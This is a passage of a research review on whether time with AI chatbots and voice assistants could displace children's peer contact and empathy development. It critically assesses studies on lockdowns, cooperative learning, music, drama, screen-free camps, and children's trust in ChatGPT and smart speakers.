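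There are also signs that empathy comes before cooperation. Wu, Bu and colleagues (2023), in *Empathy and cooperation vary with gender in Chinese junior high school adolescents*, surveyed 246 eighth-graders twice, four months apart. Empathy in the first survey correlated with willingness to cooperate in the second at 0.29. Willingness to cooperate is fairly stable, so part of that correlation reflects how cooperative pupils already were. We calculate from the reported correlations that it falls to about 0.19 when cooperation in the first survey is held fixed. The evidence is also limited because pupils rated themselves on both measures.

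Few observational studies look at the kind of contact children have, or measure both cognitive and affective empathy. Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) did both in *Perceived cooperative learning climate in physical education and empathy*, a study of 2,173 pupils in grades 4 to 6 in Chengdu, China. Pupils who reported more cooperation and mutual help in PE lessons also reported more cognitive empathy (β = 0.33) and affective empathy (β = 0.31). These links are larger than most in this field, probably in part because each pupil answered all the questions in the same 15 minutes. More empathetic pupils may also describe the same lesson as more cooperative than their classmates do. Trials that assign classes to cooperative activities can rule this out.

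### Children cut off from others

Lockdowns separated children from their peers regardless of whether they were shy, popular or clever, which makes them a better test of the effects of isolation than most. Scott and colleagues had been testing preschoolers aged three and a half to five and a half in Merced County, California, since 2019, for a study of income and development. They had to stop in March 2020 and resumed in September 2021, so they could compare 41 children tested before lockdown with 55 tested after it.

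In the less educated and poorer half of families, children tested after lockdown did worse on the false-belief tasks than those tested before. The odds of a correct answer on the two standard tasks were about 2.7 times as high before lockdown as after, though with so few children the true figure could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 5.9. The gap on the easy picture-book task was larger and even less certain. Children from the better-off half showed no gap on either. The groups tested before and after lockdown scored alike on language and self-control, and the later group was no worse at remembering where the toy was, so the difference seems specific to reasoning about beliefs.

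Missing playmates could explain this, since the stay-at-home order lasted until June 2021 and closed preschools and playgrounds. But it closed them for better-off children too. Scott and colleagues suggest another possible explanation, that lockdown strained poorer parents most, and that parents under strain talk less to their children and ask fewer questions about what people think and want. They had no records of whom any child had seen or talked to, so they couldn't test either explanation. The children's ages also make playmates a less likely cause. The average child they tested in autumn 2022 would have been about two when lockdown began, and some of those they tested in late 2023 would have been newborns, who miss little without playdates but may miss a lot if nobody has the energy to talk to them.

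Studies of deaf children separate the effects of conversation from those of company more clearly. Most deaf children have hearing parents, many of whom can't sign when the child is born, so the child may grow up in a busy home and play with other children while following little of what anybody says about thoughts and feelings. *Rethinking the Relationship between Social Experience and False-Belief Understanding* reports that these children do worse than hearing children on false-belief tasks, as do children in cultures where parents seldom talk to them about the mind. Grammar alone doesn't explain the deficit, which remains after controlling for the children's command of syntax, according to *Theory of mind and executive functions in sighted children of blind parents*. Deafness itself doesn't explain it either, since Schick and colleagues (2007) found that deaf children whose deaf parents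 had signed to them from the start did as well as hearing children of the same age.

Hearing what people say may not be enough, however. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Development in Children With Congenital Visual Impairment*, tested children aged seven to ten, when most children find the ordinary false-belief task easy. The 23 totally blind children scored below the 60 sighted children, and the 33 with some sight scored in between. Blind children can hear everything people say but can't see their faces or what they are looking at. The size of the gap depended on the children's verbal ability, which suggests that language can make up for some of what they miss.

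Unlike only children in lockdown, children in institutions lived among other children but had few adults who knew them. Colvert and colleagues (2008) tested theory of mind in 11-year-olds whom British families had adopted from Romania, most of them from institutions in very poor condition, using stories in which characters lie, joke or bluff. The Romanian children understood the stories less well than children adopted within Britain, and the gap was larger for those who had spent more than six months in an institution. The Romanian children had also lacked good food, medical care and much else, so the comparison can't show which deprivation caused the difference, but it can show that having other children around doesn't make up for severe neglect.

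Children who are neglected or abused in ordinary homes tend to have the same kind of difficulty. *A Systematic Review of the Relationship Between Maltreatment and Mentalization* describes a study in which 56% of maltreated children showed false-belief understanding, compared with 71% of other children from poor families and 78% from middle-income ones. Maltreatment still predicted failure on the false-belief tests after the researchers controlled for age and family income. Many of the maltreated children presumably had siblings and playmates as other children do, but they differed in how the adults at home treated them.

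### American pupils' social skills, 1998 to 2016

If small losses of contact did lasting damage, children who grew up with more screens should have poorer social skills than earlier children. Downey and Gibbs (2020), in *Kids These Days*, compared American children who started kindergarten in 1998 with those who started in 2010, following both groups through fifth grade. Teachers rated the later group no lower than the earlier one at making friends, getting on with children unlike themselves, comforting others and noticing their feelings. Parents' ratings showed no decline either. Within the later group, children who spent a lot of time on screens developed much like those who spent little, but children who used online games or social networks many times a day were rated somewhat lower.

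Teachers probably judge a pupil against other pupils they know, so a slow decline that affected every child equally might not show in their ratings. The comparison also ended before children had chatbots that could hold a conversation and present themselves as friends. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that any new device harms children's social skills. One reason may be that screens did not reduce time at school. A child who watched videos all evening still spent six hours a day with 20 or 30 classmates, while lockdown took those hours away. This fits Banerjee and colleagues' suggestion that ordinary contact is enough and that harm comes when a child has too little of it.

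### Peers or conversation with anyone

The strongest evidence for the preschool years concerns talk, mostly with adults. In Devine and Hughes's *Let's Talk*, parents who talked more about thoughts and feelings had children who later did better on false-belief tasks. The parents' mind-mindedness and their own skill at reading minds did not predict the children's performance. In *Linguistic Markers of Theory of Mind in Spontaneous Speech*, mothers looked at pictures with their two- to four-year-olds. The more words like "think" and "want" the mothers used, the better the children later did, even after allowing for the children's earlier scores and language and the mothers' education. Children with good early scores did not go on to hear more such talk, so the talk seems to have come first.

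Experiments support this reading. *Training children's theory of mind (2016)*, a meta-analysis of 45 studies with 1,529 children, found that teaching children about other people's minds raised their theory-of-mind scores by 0.75 of a standard deviation compared with control groups, so a typical trained child would outscore about 77% of untrained ones. These studies show that children can learn this skill from lessons, without spending more time playing with each other. They don't show that the children became better friends, because the programmes were short and most of the outcomes were tests much like the training.

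Children also talk to each other about what people think and want, especially during pretend play. Banerjee and colleagues cite longitudinal studies in which the way young friends played together predicted how well they later understood beliefs and emotions. A preschool friend is one more person to have these conversations with, and perhaps an unusually good one, because two four-year-olds who want the same tricycle each have a reason to find out what the other will accept. But a child with attentive parents and a talkative older sister would probably learn that beliefs can be false even with few playmates, since each source of this learning has a similar, modest link with the scores.

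Peers become more important after about age seven. The social blunders that matter at this age mostly happen between classmates, where an adult is less likely to explain afterwards that, for example, a child who insulted a painting didn't know his classmate had made it. Rejection by classmates predicted slower learning about such blunders, even after the researchers controlled for vocabulary and earlier scores. They didn't measure family conversation, however, so a difficult home could still explain both the rejection and the slower learning.

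None of these tests measures how well children comfort a friend, give way or make up after a quarrel, the skills that Maheux and Clark fear children won't practise with a compliant chatbot. The closest measure is kindness, which is as weakly linked to theory of mind as popularity is. So step 3 is reasonably well supported for children whom others exclude or nobody talks to, but weakly supported for children who have ordinary company and would have slightly less of it.

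So what a child might lose by spending an hour with a chatbot depends on age. For a four-year-old, whether the hour replaces talk with a parent matters at least as much as whether it replaces play with another child. For a ten-year-old, the loss depends on how many friends she has. If young children learn about minds from conversation with almost anyone, a talking toy that asked what the teddy bear was thinking might teach them something too. These studies didn't test that possibility, because no child in them had a machine to talk to.

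## Experiments with group activities

Researchers can't randomly assign siblings or best friends, but they can randomly choose which schools change their lessons, and so test whether time with other children increases empathy. The most direct test of step 3 would give some children an extra hour a day with friends, give others an hour less, and compare them a year later, but few parents would agree to the reduction. Most trials instead keep the time children spend together the same and change what they do in it. These trials are therefore better evidence on which activities teach empathy than on what children lose by seeing less of their friends.

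### Cooperative learning

Group work can leave one pupil doing the thinking while the others copy, as De Lisi noted, and if the teacher grades on a curve, that pupil also has a reason not to help. Cooperative learning tackles both problems by structuring lessons so that pupils in a small group succeed only if every member does. Van Ryzin (2023), in *Peer Learning Guide*, describes several formats. In the best known, the jigsaw, a lesson on ancient Egypt for groups of three could run like this:

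1. The teacher draws the groups at random, so that no child is left unpicked, and gives one pupil in each group the economy, another the government and the third the religion.
2. The pupils with religion leave their groups, study it together and prepare something to teach from. The others do the same with their topics.
3. Each pupil goes back and teaches her topic to the other two, who haven't studied it.
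4. Everybody takes a quiz alone. If all three score above 80%, each earns a bonus, but a poor score never lowers anybody else's mark.
5. The group discusses what went well and what to change, and each pupil tells the others something specific they did that helped.

The teacher also names a social skill at the start, such as checking that everyone understands, and counts how often she hears children use it. A girl explaining Egyptian religion must notice when a classmate doesn't understand, and she can't order him to listen. This is close to Piaget's reasoning about equals, who have to persuade each other.

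Mark Van Ryzin of the Oregon Research Institute and Cary Roseth of Michigan State University tested cooperative learning in 15 rural middle schools in the Pacific Northwest of the United States. They matched schools on size and intake, then randomly assigned seven to train their teachers and eight to wait. Teachers received three half-days of training in the first year and one in the second (Van Ryzin, Roseth and Biglan, 2020, *Mediators of Effects of Cooperative Learning on Prosocial Behavior in Middle School*). They then used the method as often as they liked, in any subject. Pupils, most of them aged 12 to 14, filled in an online survey in the autumn and spring of seventh grade and again in eighth. The first reports covered 1,460 pupils, and later ones included newcomers, for a total of 1,890.

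Blueprints' *Cooperative Learning*, a review by a registry that rates programmes for young people, gives the survey items and the timing of the results.

| Outcome | What pupils rated about themselves | Reported effect | When trained schools did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affective empathy | Three items, such as feeling sad after being with a sad friend | Between 0.26 and 0.45 | Second and third surveys |
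| Cognitive empathy | Three items, such as noticing quickly that a friend is angry | Between 0.26 and 0.45 | Second and third surveys |
| Bullying | Five items, such as teasing others or spreading rumours | −0.30 | Second, third and fourth surveys |
| Prosocial behaviour | Three items, such as sharing and offering help | 0.33 | Second, third and fourth surveys |
| Feeling accepted by classmates | Four items, such as feeling ignored (reversed) | 0.10 | Second survey |

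Van Ryzin's guide gives a single range for both kinds of empathy, so it isn't clear which one rose more. The researchers traced part of the fall in bullying to affective empathy, but found that the rise in cognitive empathy made no difference, as one would expect if some bullies already know how their victims feel.

The 0.33 for prosocial behaviour measures how much training changed the pace at which pupils' answers shifted. On a scale from 1 to 3, the average for all pupils fell from 2.54 to 2.38 over the two years. Van Ryzin later reported to Blueprints a d of 0.52 for the end of eighth grade. If that applies to these averages, pupils in the trained schools finished about where they had started, near 2.5, while the others dropped to about 2.25. So cooperative learning may have prevented a decline in kindness, but it probably didn't make pupils kinder than they had been at twelve.

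According to the theory behind the method, pupils who depend on each other come to feel closer and then treat each other better. Training raised the feeling of being accepted by 0.10, and each unit of that feeling raised prosocial behaviour by 0.19, so this path explains only about 0.02 (0.10 × 0.19) of the increase in prosocial behaviour, compared with 0.30 by other routes. Van Ryzin and colleagues suggest that new norms among pupils, or teachers' praise for helping, may account for the rest. If praise accounts for most of it, the trial is evidence about good teaching as much as about peers.

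Praise also makes the survey harder to trust. Pupils in the trained schools had heard for two years that helping and sharing were good, so they may have become more likely to tick "I usually share with others" whether or not they shared more. Every measure in the table is the pupil's own rating. Ratings by teachers or parents would have helped, and the researchers recommend them for future work.

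The size of the effect on bullying is uncertain. According to Blueprints, the effect after the first year was significant only among pupils who had started out on the margins of school life, not across all pupils. When the researchers analysed all four surveys together, they found an overall reduction. A re-analysis that Van Ryzin supplied in 2023, limited to pupils present from the start, gave a d of 0.89, which would mean that the typical pupil in a trained school bullied less than about 81% of pupils elsewhere. Anti-bullying programmes usually have small effects, so it would be surprising if a few half-days of teacher training did so much better, particularly since teachers only partly adopted the method. In the education magazine Kappan, Van Ryzin and Roseth reported that many teachers used it to some degree, but that some lessons left out the coaching in social skills or the discussion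 at the end.

The people who ran the trial also had a stake in the method. Its developers, David and Roger Johnson, trained the teachers alongside Van Ryzin and Roseth. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database, mentions this, and Blueprints notes that the developer did the study, but both still rate the programme "Promising". In the trial's favour, observers who didn't know which schools' teachers had been trained found more interdependence in those schools' lessons, though training accounted for only 10% of the variation between lessons.

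Blueprints also warns that 15 schools may be too few, so that the tests overstate how certain the results are. Differences between schools accounted for 2% to 11% of the variation in pupils' answers. With about 126 pupils per school, the 1,890 pupils provide only as much statistical information as about 130 to 540 independent pupils. With 130, a true difference of 0.26 standard deviations in empathy would be hard to tell from chance.

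Van Ryzin and other colleagues later ran a second trial with 813 pupils in 12 middle and high schools. The researchers asked teachers to give at least two cooperative lessons a month, using software that supplied templates. Pupils in the schools that used the software again reported more prosocial behaviour and better relations with each other. Blueprints didn't certify this trial, because some of the measures were unreliable and it had even fewer schools than the first. The trial is still a useful example, because the software helped teachers get pupils to work together rather than acting as a partner itself.

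The older research on cooperative learning is much larger. Roseth, Johnson and Johnson (2008), in *Promoting Early Adolescents' Achievement and Peer Relationships*, pooled 148 studies of more than 17,000 early adolescents. They compared cooperative classes, where pupils reach their goals by helping each other, with competitive classes, where a pupil does well only if others do worse, and individualistic classes, where pupils' results don't affect each other.

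| Compared with | Gain in achievement | Gain in relations with peers |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive classes | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Individualistic classes | 0.55 | 0.42 |

The second row matters more for displacement by AI tutors, because a pupil who works through exercises alone on a screen is in an individualistic class, whatever the software can do. A gain of 0.42 means the typical pupil in a cooperative class got on better with classmates than about 66% of those who worked alone. The Johnsons were again evaluating their own approach, and good relations aren't the same as empathy. But the finding that pupils like each other more when they depend on each other comes from 148 studies rather than one trial's survey.

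These experiments don't show that less time with peers does harm, because pupils in the waiting schools spent the same hours with the same classmates. If the effects are real, pupils learn more from activities that require them to rely on each other than from sitting in the same room, and a school where everyone works silently side by side has already lost much of that benefit, even without AI.

### Making music together

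In *Joint music making promotes prosocial behavior in 4-year-old children*, Kirschner and Tomasello (2010) tested whether music makes people more cooperative. They studied 96 German four-year-olds, in pairs who knew each other from day care. Each pair spent three minutes helping an adult wake nine toy frogs around a blanket that served as a pond. Half the pairs danced, sang and scraped the wooden frogs in time with a song. The other half walked and crawled around the same pond, made the frogs hop, and spoke the song's words without a beat.

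Afterwards each child carried a tube of marbles towards a machine that "ground" them into fish food. One tube had a false bottom, so its marbles spilled across the floor. With the adults out of the room, the other child could help pick them up or continue with her own. In a second game, the pair could work two marble slides separately or together. Children who had made music helped each other more and cooperated more.

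Baier, Wöllner and Wolf (2021), in *Interpersonal Musical Synchronization and Prosocial Behavior in Children*, repeated the helping test with 84 children in four kindergartens. Some pairs sang, some tapped the frogs in time and some only spoke the words. Children who sang or tapped were no more likely to help than those who only spoke. This is weak evidence against the original result, because each version had only 14 pairs. An experiment of that size would detect a rise in the share of children who helped from 30% to 70% only a little over half the time. The experiment also separated singing from tapping, which may work only in combination, and kept the adult in the room behind a screen. In Kirschner's own later work with Beatriz Ilari, two- to four-year-olds who drummed with an adult were also no more willing to help or share with that adult afterwards.

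Three minutes may be too short. In Rabinowitch, Cross and Burnard (2013), primary-school children who played musical games over a school year ended with more emotional empathy than a comparison group. Baier and colleagues cite this study when they suggest that long-term musical training may have effects that brief exposure can't produce.

In music trials, the comparison children usually have company too. In both pond experiments, every child spent the same few minutes with the same friend, so the results are evidence about whether singing is a better use of that time than talking, but they can't establish what the friend contributed.

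### Pretend play and drama

Pretend play has a stronger reputation than music, partly because of Vygotsky and partly because children who pretend more tend to do better on false-belief tasks. *The Impact of Pretend Play on Children's Development* (Lillard et al., 2013) reviews the research and weighs three explanations. Pretending might be essential to development, it might be one of several routes to the same skills, or it might be a by-product of something else that teaches those skills. As an example of the third, a boy whose mother plays shops with him probably also hears her talk about what the customer wants, and he may learn from that talk rather than from the pretending.

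The review found little support for the first explanation. Well-conducted studies found inconsistent correlations between pretend play and theory of mind, and gains from some earlier training experiments disappeared when the experimenter who tested the children didn't know which ones had been trained. An experimenter who knows may unconsciously encourage the trained children more. The evidence on social skills also leaned against the idea that pretending is essential. Lillard and colleagues didn't conclude that pretend play is useless, and they called for better experiments. But the review doesn't support objecting to a toy that replaces an hour of make-believe on the grounds that pretending is a uniquely important way to learn about minds.

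A recent trial of drama for schoolchildren also found no benefit for empathy. *Feasibility and Preliminary Effects of the Renkli Adımlar Game- and Drama-Based Program* (Sezer Balcı, Günal and colleagues, 2026) reports on 79 Turkish third- and fourth-graders. Forty of them had six weekly 40-minute sessions with cooperative games, stories, role-play and puppets playing a bully and a victim, while the other 39 had their usual lessons. Empathy scores rose by 0.39 points in the drama group and 0.44 in the comparison group.

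Separate tests within each group also found a significant rise in empathy among the drama pupils but not among the others, although the drama pupils' average rise was no larger. A significant result in one group but not in the other doesn't mean that the groups differ. Sezer Balcı and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim an effect on empathy.

Bullying and victimisation did fall more in the drama group, but the differences were only borderline significant. The paper gives p = 0.050 for bullying and 0.040 for victimisation, but the test statistic for victimisation is the smaller of the two (3.870 against 3.959), so its p-value must be larger, at about 0.053. The drama pupils also began with far higher victimisation scores, 24.9 against 14.3, and an unusually high average tends to drop when measured again. The most serious problem is that one school had the programme and one didn't,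 so anything else that happened in either school that spring, such as a new head teacher or the departure of one aggressive pupil, could look like an effect of the puppets. Both teachers who gave feedback thought the puppets worked best, and one said they helped children understand how a victim might feel, which the trial's measure of empathy may have missed.

### Five days at camp without screens

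*Five days at outdoor education camp without screens improves preteen skills* (Uhls, Michikyan and colleagues, 2014) comes closer than the other experiments to changing how much time children spend with others. The participants were sixth-graders from one state school in Southern California. Fifty-one spent Monday to Friday at a nature camp, where they shared cabins, hiked, built emergency shelters and had no phones, computers or television. Another 54, from the next year's class, had an ordinary school week. Both groups normally spent about four and a half hours a day texting, watching television and playing video games.

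The children took two tests on the Monday and again on the Friday. In the first, they saw 48 photographs of faces for two seconds each and wrote down whether the person was happy, sad, angry or afraid. In the second, they watched five short scenes with the words removed and described what each character felt.

| | Monday | Friday | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on faces, camp | 14.02 | 9.41 | 4.61 fewer |
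| Errors on faces, school | 12.24 | 9.81 | 2.43 fewer |
| Video score, camp | 26% | 31% | 5 points higher |
| Video score, school | 28% | 28% | None |

The campers improved more on both tests, with d = 0.33 for faces and 0.66 for the videos, but the differences in raw scores look smaller. The school group also made fewer errors on the faces by Friday, probably because they had seen the test before. The campers reduced their errors by 2.18 more than the school group did, but they had started with 1.78 more errors, so about four-fifths of their advantage was catching up. By Friday the two groups were less than half an error apart. Each video test was worth 41 or 45 points, with two points for a correctly named emotion, so a rise of five percentage points is about one more emotion recognised in five scenes.

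The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield, who had warned that digital technology harms young minds, called the study brilliant. Jarrett (2014), in *Did a five-day camp without digital devices really boost children's interpersonal skills?*, a critique published by the British Psychological Society, objected that the camp week and the school week differed in so many ways that nobody could tell which difference mattered. The campers may have been nervous or excited on Monday, when they took the first test straight after leaving the bus, and cheerful on Friday after a week in the woods with friends. The children at school may have been tired by then. The study didn't assign children to the groups at random, and the paper doesn't mention keeping the testers unaware of who had been where. However, Jarrett overstates the gap between the groups at the start, because he gives the school group's score as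 nine errors, which would mean the campers made five more errors, while the paper reports 12.24.

Uhls and colleagues accept that they can't separate the effects of the absence of screens, the natural setting and the time with other children. They think the children improved because of the time together, since being in nature isn't inherently social and seems an unlikely way to learn to read faces. That is a reasonable argument against the setting as the cause, but it doesn't rule out the absence of screens. A study with four groups could test both explanations: a camp with phones, a camp without them, an ordinary week with phones and an ordinary week without. Both camps would do better if time together were the cause, while both groups without phones would do better if the absence of screens were. Uhls and colleagues considered a comparison with a camp that used screens, but rejected it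 because such camps cost about $2,000 a week and attract children who already like technology.

Even a perfect version of this experiment would test an extreme change. The campers lived with their classmates and gave up more than four hours of screens a day, mostly television and games. Swapping half an hour with friends for a chatbot is a much smaller change, and its effect on these tests after one week would probably be too small to measure. Small losses could still add up over years, but the researchers didn't test the children again after Friday.

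### When adults teach children about minds

The training studies described above found that lessons from adults raise children's theory-of-mind scores. The next question is how far that gain extends to empathy.

*Mentalization-based interventions in schools for enhancing socio-emotional competencies and positive behaviour*, a systematic review, includes an Italian study by Ornaghi and colleagues (2014) of 110 pupils aged six to eight. After hearing illustrated stories, some pupils talked about the characters' emotions while the rest drew a picture. The pupils who talked did better on theory of mind, by roughly 0.7 standard deviations, and on cognitive empathy, by roughly 0.5. The groups did not differ on affective empathy. The gain in understanding emotions lasted at least six months. The researchers didn't assign pupils at random, so the groups may have differed in unmeasured ways.

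Talk with an adult can therefore teach a child to work out what somebody feels, without help from a friend. It is less clear that talk teaches her to share the feeling. The cooperative learning trial and the year of musical games both reported gains in affective empathy, but the trial relied on three self-report questions and the musical games study was small. If further studies confirm this difference, an AI that discusses feelings well could replace some of what children learn from each other about reading people, but much less of what makes them care about others.

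Adults may also affect how well a lesson works without helping to teach it. In *Reducing Bullying through Empathy Training*, an experimenter taught 64 Romanian third-graders a five-day empathy course. It worked only when the children's own teacher was in the room, although the teacher took no part. The children may have paid more attention in front of someone whose opinion of them would still matter after the course ended.

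Skills that children learn in lessons don't always carry over to the rest of their lives. The same systematic review describes a course in emotional skills for 217 autistic children aged seven to thirteen in Australia. Their teachers reported large, lasting improvements in emotional competence, but their parents reported no significant change, and general measures of social skills didn't improve.

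## Laboratory studies of voice assistants and chatbots

Experiments with voice assistants and chatbots bear mainly on step 4, the claim that AI doesn't supply what children learn from each other. Researchers have a child interact with a machine, a person or both, and record which one she asks, how much she says and whether she later treats people differently. These experiments can't measure lost time with friends, because an hour in a laboratory doesn't change the rest of the child's week.

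### A choice between ChatGPT and a parent

Kim Astor and Gustaf Gredebäck of Uppsala University in Sweden, with Katja Kallin and Adam Ström, published an experiment on whom children turn to in the journal Computers in Human Behavior Reports in September 2026. SmarterArticles' *Mum or the Machine* (2026) gives a detailed account. The researchers tested 35 six-year-olds and 35 eight-year-olds during 2025. Each child could consult two sources by voice alone, one of their parents, who waited in a nearby room with a smartphone, and ChatGPT's voice mode on an iPad. The researchers first told ChatGPT the child's name and interests. The child then chatted with it for about five minutes and saw a short demonstration of what it could do.

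The children then got 21 questions, seven of each kind. Factual questions had a settled answer, such as how far the moon is from the earth. Personal questions were about the child, such as what her first word was. Social inference questions were about interpreting other people's behavior, such as what it means if someone looks at you a lot but doesn't say anything. For each question the child picked a source, and only that source answered. The researchers muted the microphones between turns so that parents didn't know when their child had chosen another source. They told ChatGPT to suit its answers to the child's age and ask no follow-up questions, and told parents to answer as they normally would.

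A child who always chose the parent scored −7 on that kind of question, and one who always chose ChatGPT scored +7. A child who chose ChatGPT for five of the seven questions would score 5 − 2 = 3, so the average scores can be converted into the share of questions for which children chose ChatGPT.

| Kind of question | Score, age six | Put to ChatGPT | Score, age eight | Put to ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
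| Factual | 2.23 | 66% | 2.09 | 65% |
| Social inference | 2.74 | 70% | 2.83 | 70% |
| Personal | −2.60 | 31% | −4.26 | 20% |

Astor and colleagues predicted that children would prefer the AI for facts and their parents for personal matters. They made no prediction about social inference, because children might think that people understand people best. The children asked ChatGPT about people slightly more often than about facts, but the difference was not significant.

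About half of the children said the AI knew the most about things, and only one of the 35 eight-year-olds said a parent knew more. One child said, "The AI knows more about everything, but my mom knows more about me." Still, 82% of the children, and 94% of the eight-year-olds, said the AI could make mistakes.

The experiment compared ChatGPT with parents, and no child could choose to ask a friend, so the results are not evidence that ChatGPT takes the place of other children. They are also weaker evidence about home life than the scores suggest. The children had just spent several minutes with a new voice that knew their names, and had no similar warm-up with the parent. All of them came from one Swedish university city, and the two age groups took part at different times. Nobody asked the children to explain their choices. A girl might, for example, prefer to ask a machine about a classmate's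 stare because it seems to know more, or because she would be embarrassed to ask her mother.

If children do the same at home, they would mainly lose conversations with their parents. Talk about what people think and want seems to help preschoolers understand minds, and a chatbot can offer such talk too. But a mother who knows that her son fell out with Oskar on Tuesday can explain Oskar's stare better than a program that has only the boy's name and hobbies. Astor and colleagues suggest that AI might also shape the concepts children use to understand others, though they didn't test this.

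### Whom children ask and whom they believe

Earlier experiments mostly compared a machine with an adult the child didn't know, and found that young children start out preferring the person. Noles, Danovitch and Shafto (2015), in *Children's Trust in Technological and Human Informants*, presented 20 four-year-olds, 20 five-year-olds and 21 students with two windows on a laptop. One showed a search program, and the other showed what the experimenter called a live video chat with a man in another city. The program and the man each answered four easy questions, such as which animal says moo, and got one wrong.

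The experimenter then asked which source she should go to with questions about unfamiliar animals, such as where pangolins sleep. Four-year-olds picked the program 28% of the time, five-year-olds 45% and students 95%. In other trials the two sources gave conflicting answers, and the children chose which was right. Four-year-olds sided with the program 40% of the time and five-year-olds 68%. So the five-year-olds were no more likely to ask the program than the other source, but they were more likely to believe it.

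Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch (2022), in *Children's Trust in and Learning From Voice Assistants*, put the change for general knowledge at about age seven. At about the same age, American children recognise that a person is more likely than a device to know personal things about someone, which fits the children's answers in Uppsala.

Other children seldom appear among the choices in this research. The exception is a Chinese study by Judith Danovitch, a psychologist at the University of Louisville, and two colleagues. They gave children aged five to eight conflicting answers, one attributed to the internet and the other to a person. For example, Mars took 600 days to go round the sun according to the internet and 700 according to their teacher. According to MIT Technology Review, the children overwhelmingly believed the teacher. They also trusted their peers' answers over the internet's, although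 they knew that their friends were only about as knowledgeable as they were.

This may not hold up, though it would be good news for friendship if it did. iPhone in Canada's *Study Shows Kids are Skeptical About Amazon Alexa's Answers* (2019) describes the rival source as a voice assistant, whereas MIT Technology Review calls it the internet, which is much harder for a six-year-old to picture. Danovitch's explanation is that children struggle to understand what such a source is and what information it could have. *When the internet is wrong* (2022), a study of 94 Chinese children of the same ages, found that they trusted the internet and a teacher equally when they had no evidence of either's past accuracy.

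Newer American research also points the other way. In the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Children's Trust in Technology* (2026), the psychologists Lauren Girouard and Susan Gelman report that by age seven, children often prefer technology to peers, teachers and other adults for science facts, current events and predictions. The disagreement could be due to country, or to date, since a seven-year-old in 2026 may have grown up with a smart speaker at home. The studies also differed in whether they measured whom children choose to ask or whom they choose to believe.

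Children can also prefer asking a machine without trusting or liking it more. Wojcik, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Children prefer to learn from smart devices*, found that 30 children aged five and six would rather learn about obscure animals from an Amazon Echo speaker than from a person, but didn't trust it more. Goldstein, Gattei and Calero (2026), in *Children's learning preferences for platforms and human informants*, asked 123 fourth- and fifth-graders how they would find out about earthquakes and about "blickets", an invented word. The children chose a "platform", which could be Google or a book, over a person in 74% of answers, yet they rated people as more trustworthy and expected to enjoy learning from them more. Children may use whatever is quickest, as adults do.

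Younger children also judge machines and people by different standards. In *Living in a digital ecology*, three- and four-year-olds trusted voice assistants and robots that had been accurate and distrusted ones that had been wrong, but kept trusting people who had made mistakes. They may still not understand how the machines work. *Theory of AI Mind* adapted the false-belief task so that two devices heard different information. Adults realised that the devices might share what they had heard, but children aged three to eight reasoned about them as if they were two separate people.

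Almost all of this research concerns factual questions, and a child who asks a speaker about Mars instead of a classmate loses little. Questions about other people, as in the Uppsala study, matter more, but none of these experiments let a child choose between asking an AI and asking a friend about them.

### Words and manners learned from a machine

Even if a machine takes no time from friends, it could change how a child behaves with them. Hiniker and colleagues (2021) tested whether children carry habits from a machine into conversations with people. Children aged five to ten talked to an AI agent that sometimes slowed its speech, and they were taught to speed it up by saying "bungo", a word they couldn't have learned elsewhere. The researchers then secretly asked each child's parent to start talking slowly. At least half the children said "bungo" to their parent while still in the laboratory,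 and 55% of the parents later reported that their child had kept using the word at home.

Because the word was invented, it is clear where the habit came from. But "bungo" is funny, and a girl who says it to her father may be sharing a joke with him rather than treating him like a machine. The parents' reports may be unreliable, and the researchers tested whether children used the word with their parents, not with other children. Most importantly, a word is much easier to pick up than the expectation Maheux worries about, that friends will never disagree. That expectation would probably take months of use to form.

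Parents more often worry about manners, because a voice assistant obeys a child who shouts at it. The evidence is thin. Bonfert and colleagues (2018) had college students use an assistant that refused impolite requests, and the students became more polite to it. They may only have learned how to get an answer, and the experiment didn't test whether they became more polite to people. Mandagere (2020) tried praise instead, in five families with children aged five to thirteen, and parents reported more polite language afterwards. The study had no comparison group, and the parents may have noticed politeness more because they knew the study was about it.

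A smart speaker that requires children to say "please" behaves more like a person whose feelings can be hurt. This could blur the difference between devices and people for a child who already treats two devices as two people. Saying "please" is also a small part of getting on with others, compared with taking turns or noticing that a friend is upset.

### Reading a story with a machine or a person

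Children can learn from a machine that asks them good questions. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Same Benefits, Different Communication Patterns*, had 117 children aged three to six listen to a story read by either a smart speaker or an adult experimenter. With some children, the reader paused to ask questions about the story and responded to their answers. Those children understood the story better, and the gain was about the same with the speaker as with the adult.

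Children answered the adult more often and at greater length than they answered the smart speaker, using a wider range of words and keeping their replies closer to the story. They spoke more clearly to the speaker, presumably because they expected it to mishear them. The speaker did as well as a person for comprehension, but children put less into the conversation with it, which matters if the goal is practice at keeping one up.

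Li and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap in how children handle misunderstandings. Children aged four to eight made up stories with a person or with a generative AI agent. Misunderstandings were more common with the AI, and children were less likely to try to clear them up, even after the researchers allowed for age and language ability. When the AI took a story in the wrong direction, children often followed it. A boy whose friend misunderstands the rules of his game has to explain them again to keep playing, but with the AI he can carry on without explaining. Better speech recognition would reduce the misunderstandings, but it wouldn't give him more practice at resolving them.

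These experiments were single sessions in which the human partner was an unfamiliar adult. Adults work hard to keep a small child talking, so the children might have said much less to another four-year-old. The experiments therefore compare AI with a better conversation partner than many children have at playtime.

AI can also encourage children to interact with other people. Xu, He and colleagues (2023) built an e-book with a bilingual character called Rosita, who asked parent and child together open-ended questions about how the story related to their lives. In response, families talked about their daily experiences and shared memories. Pantoja and colleagues (2019) found something similar among three- and four-year-olds playing together, using a voice agent to draw them back into the game. A hidden researcher chose what the agent said.

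### Confiding and the way a chatbot talks

Functional displacement would do the most harm if children took their secrets and troubles to a machine instead of a friend. In most experiments on this, researchers ask children what they would do. PsyPost's *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans* describes one in which children watched videos of a robot and a person naming objects, then said which of the two they would rather tell a secret. A child may pick the robot because it is exciting, so her answer is a poor guide to whom she would tell about a quarrel with her best friend.

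The Uppsala children preferred their parents for personal questions, but they were seeking information that only a parent had rather than disclosing anything, so this preference isn't evidence about confiding either. Young children may also have fewer reasons to keep information private. Girouard and Gelman found that children under about eleven saw little wrong with a stranger tracking someone's belongings or looking at photographs that person had stored online.

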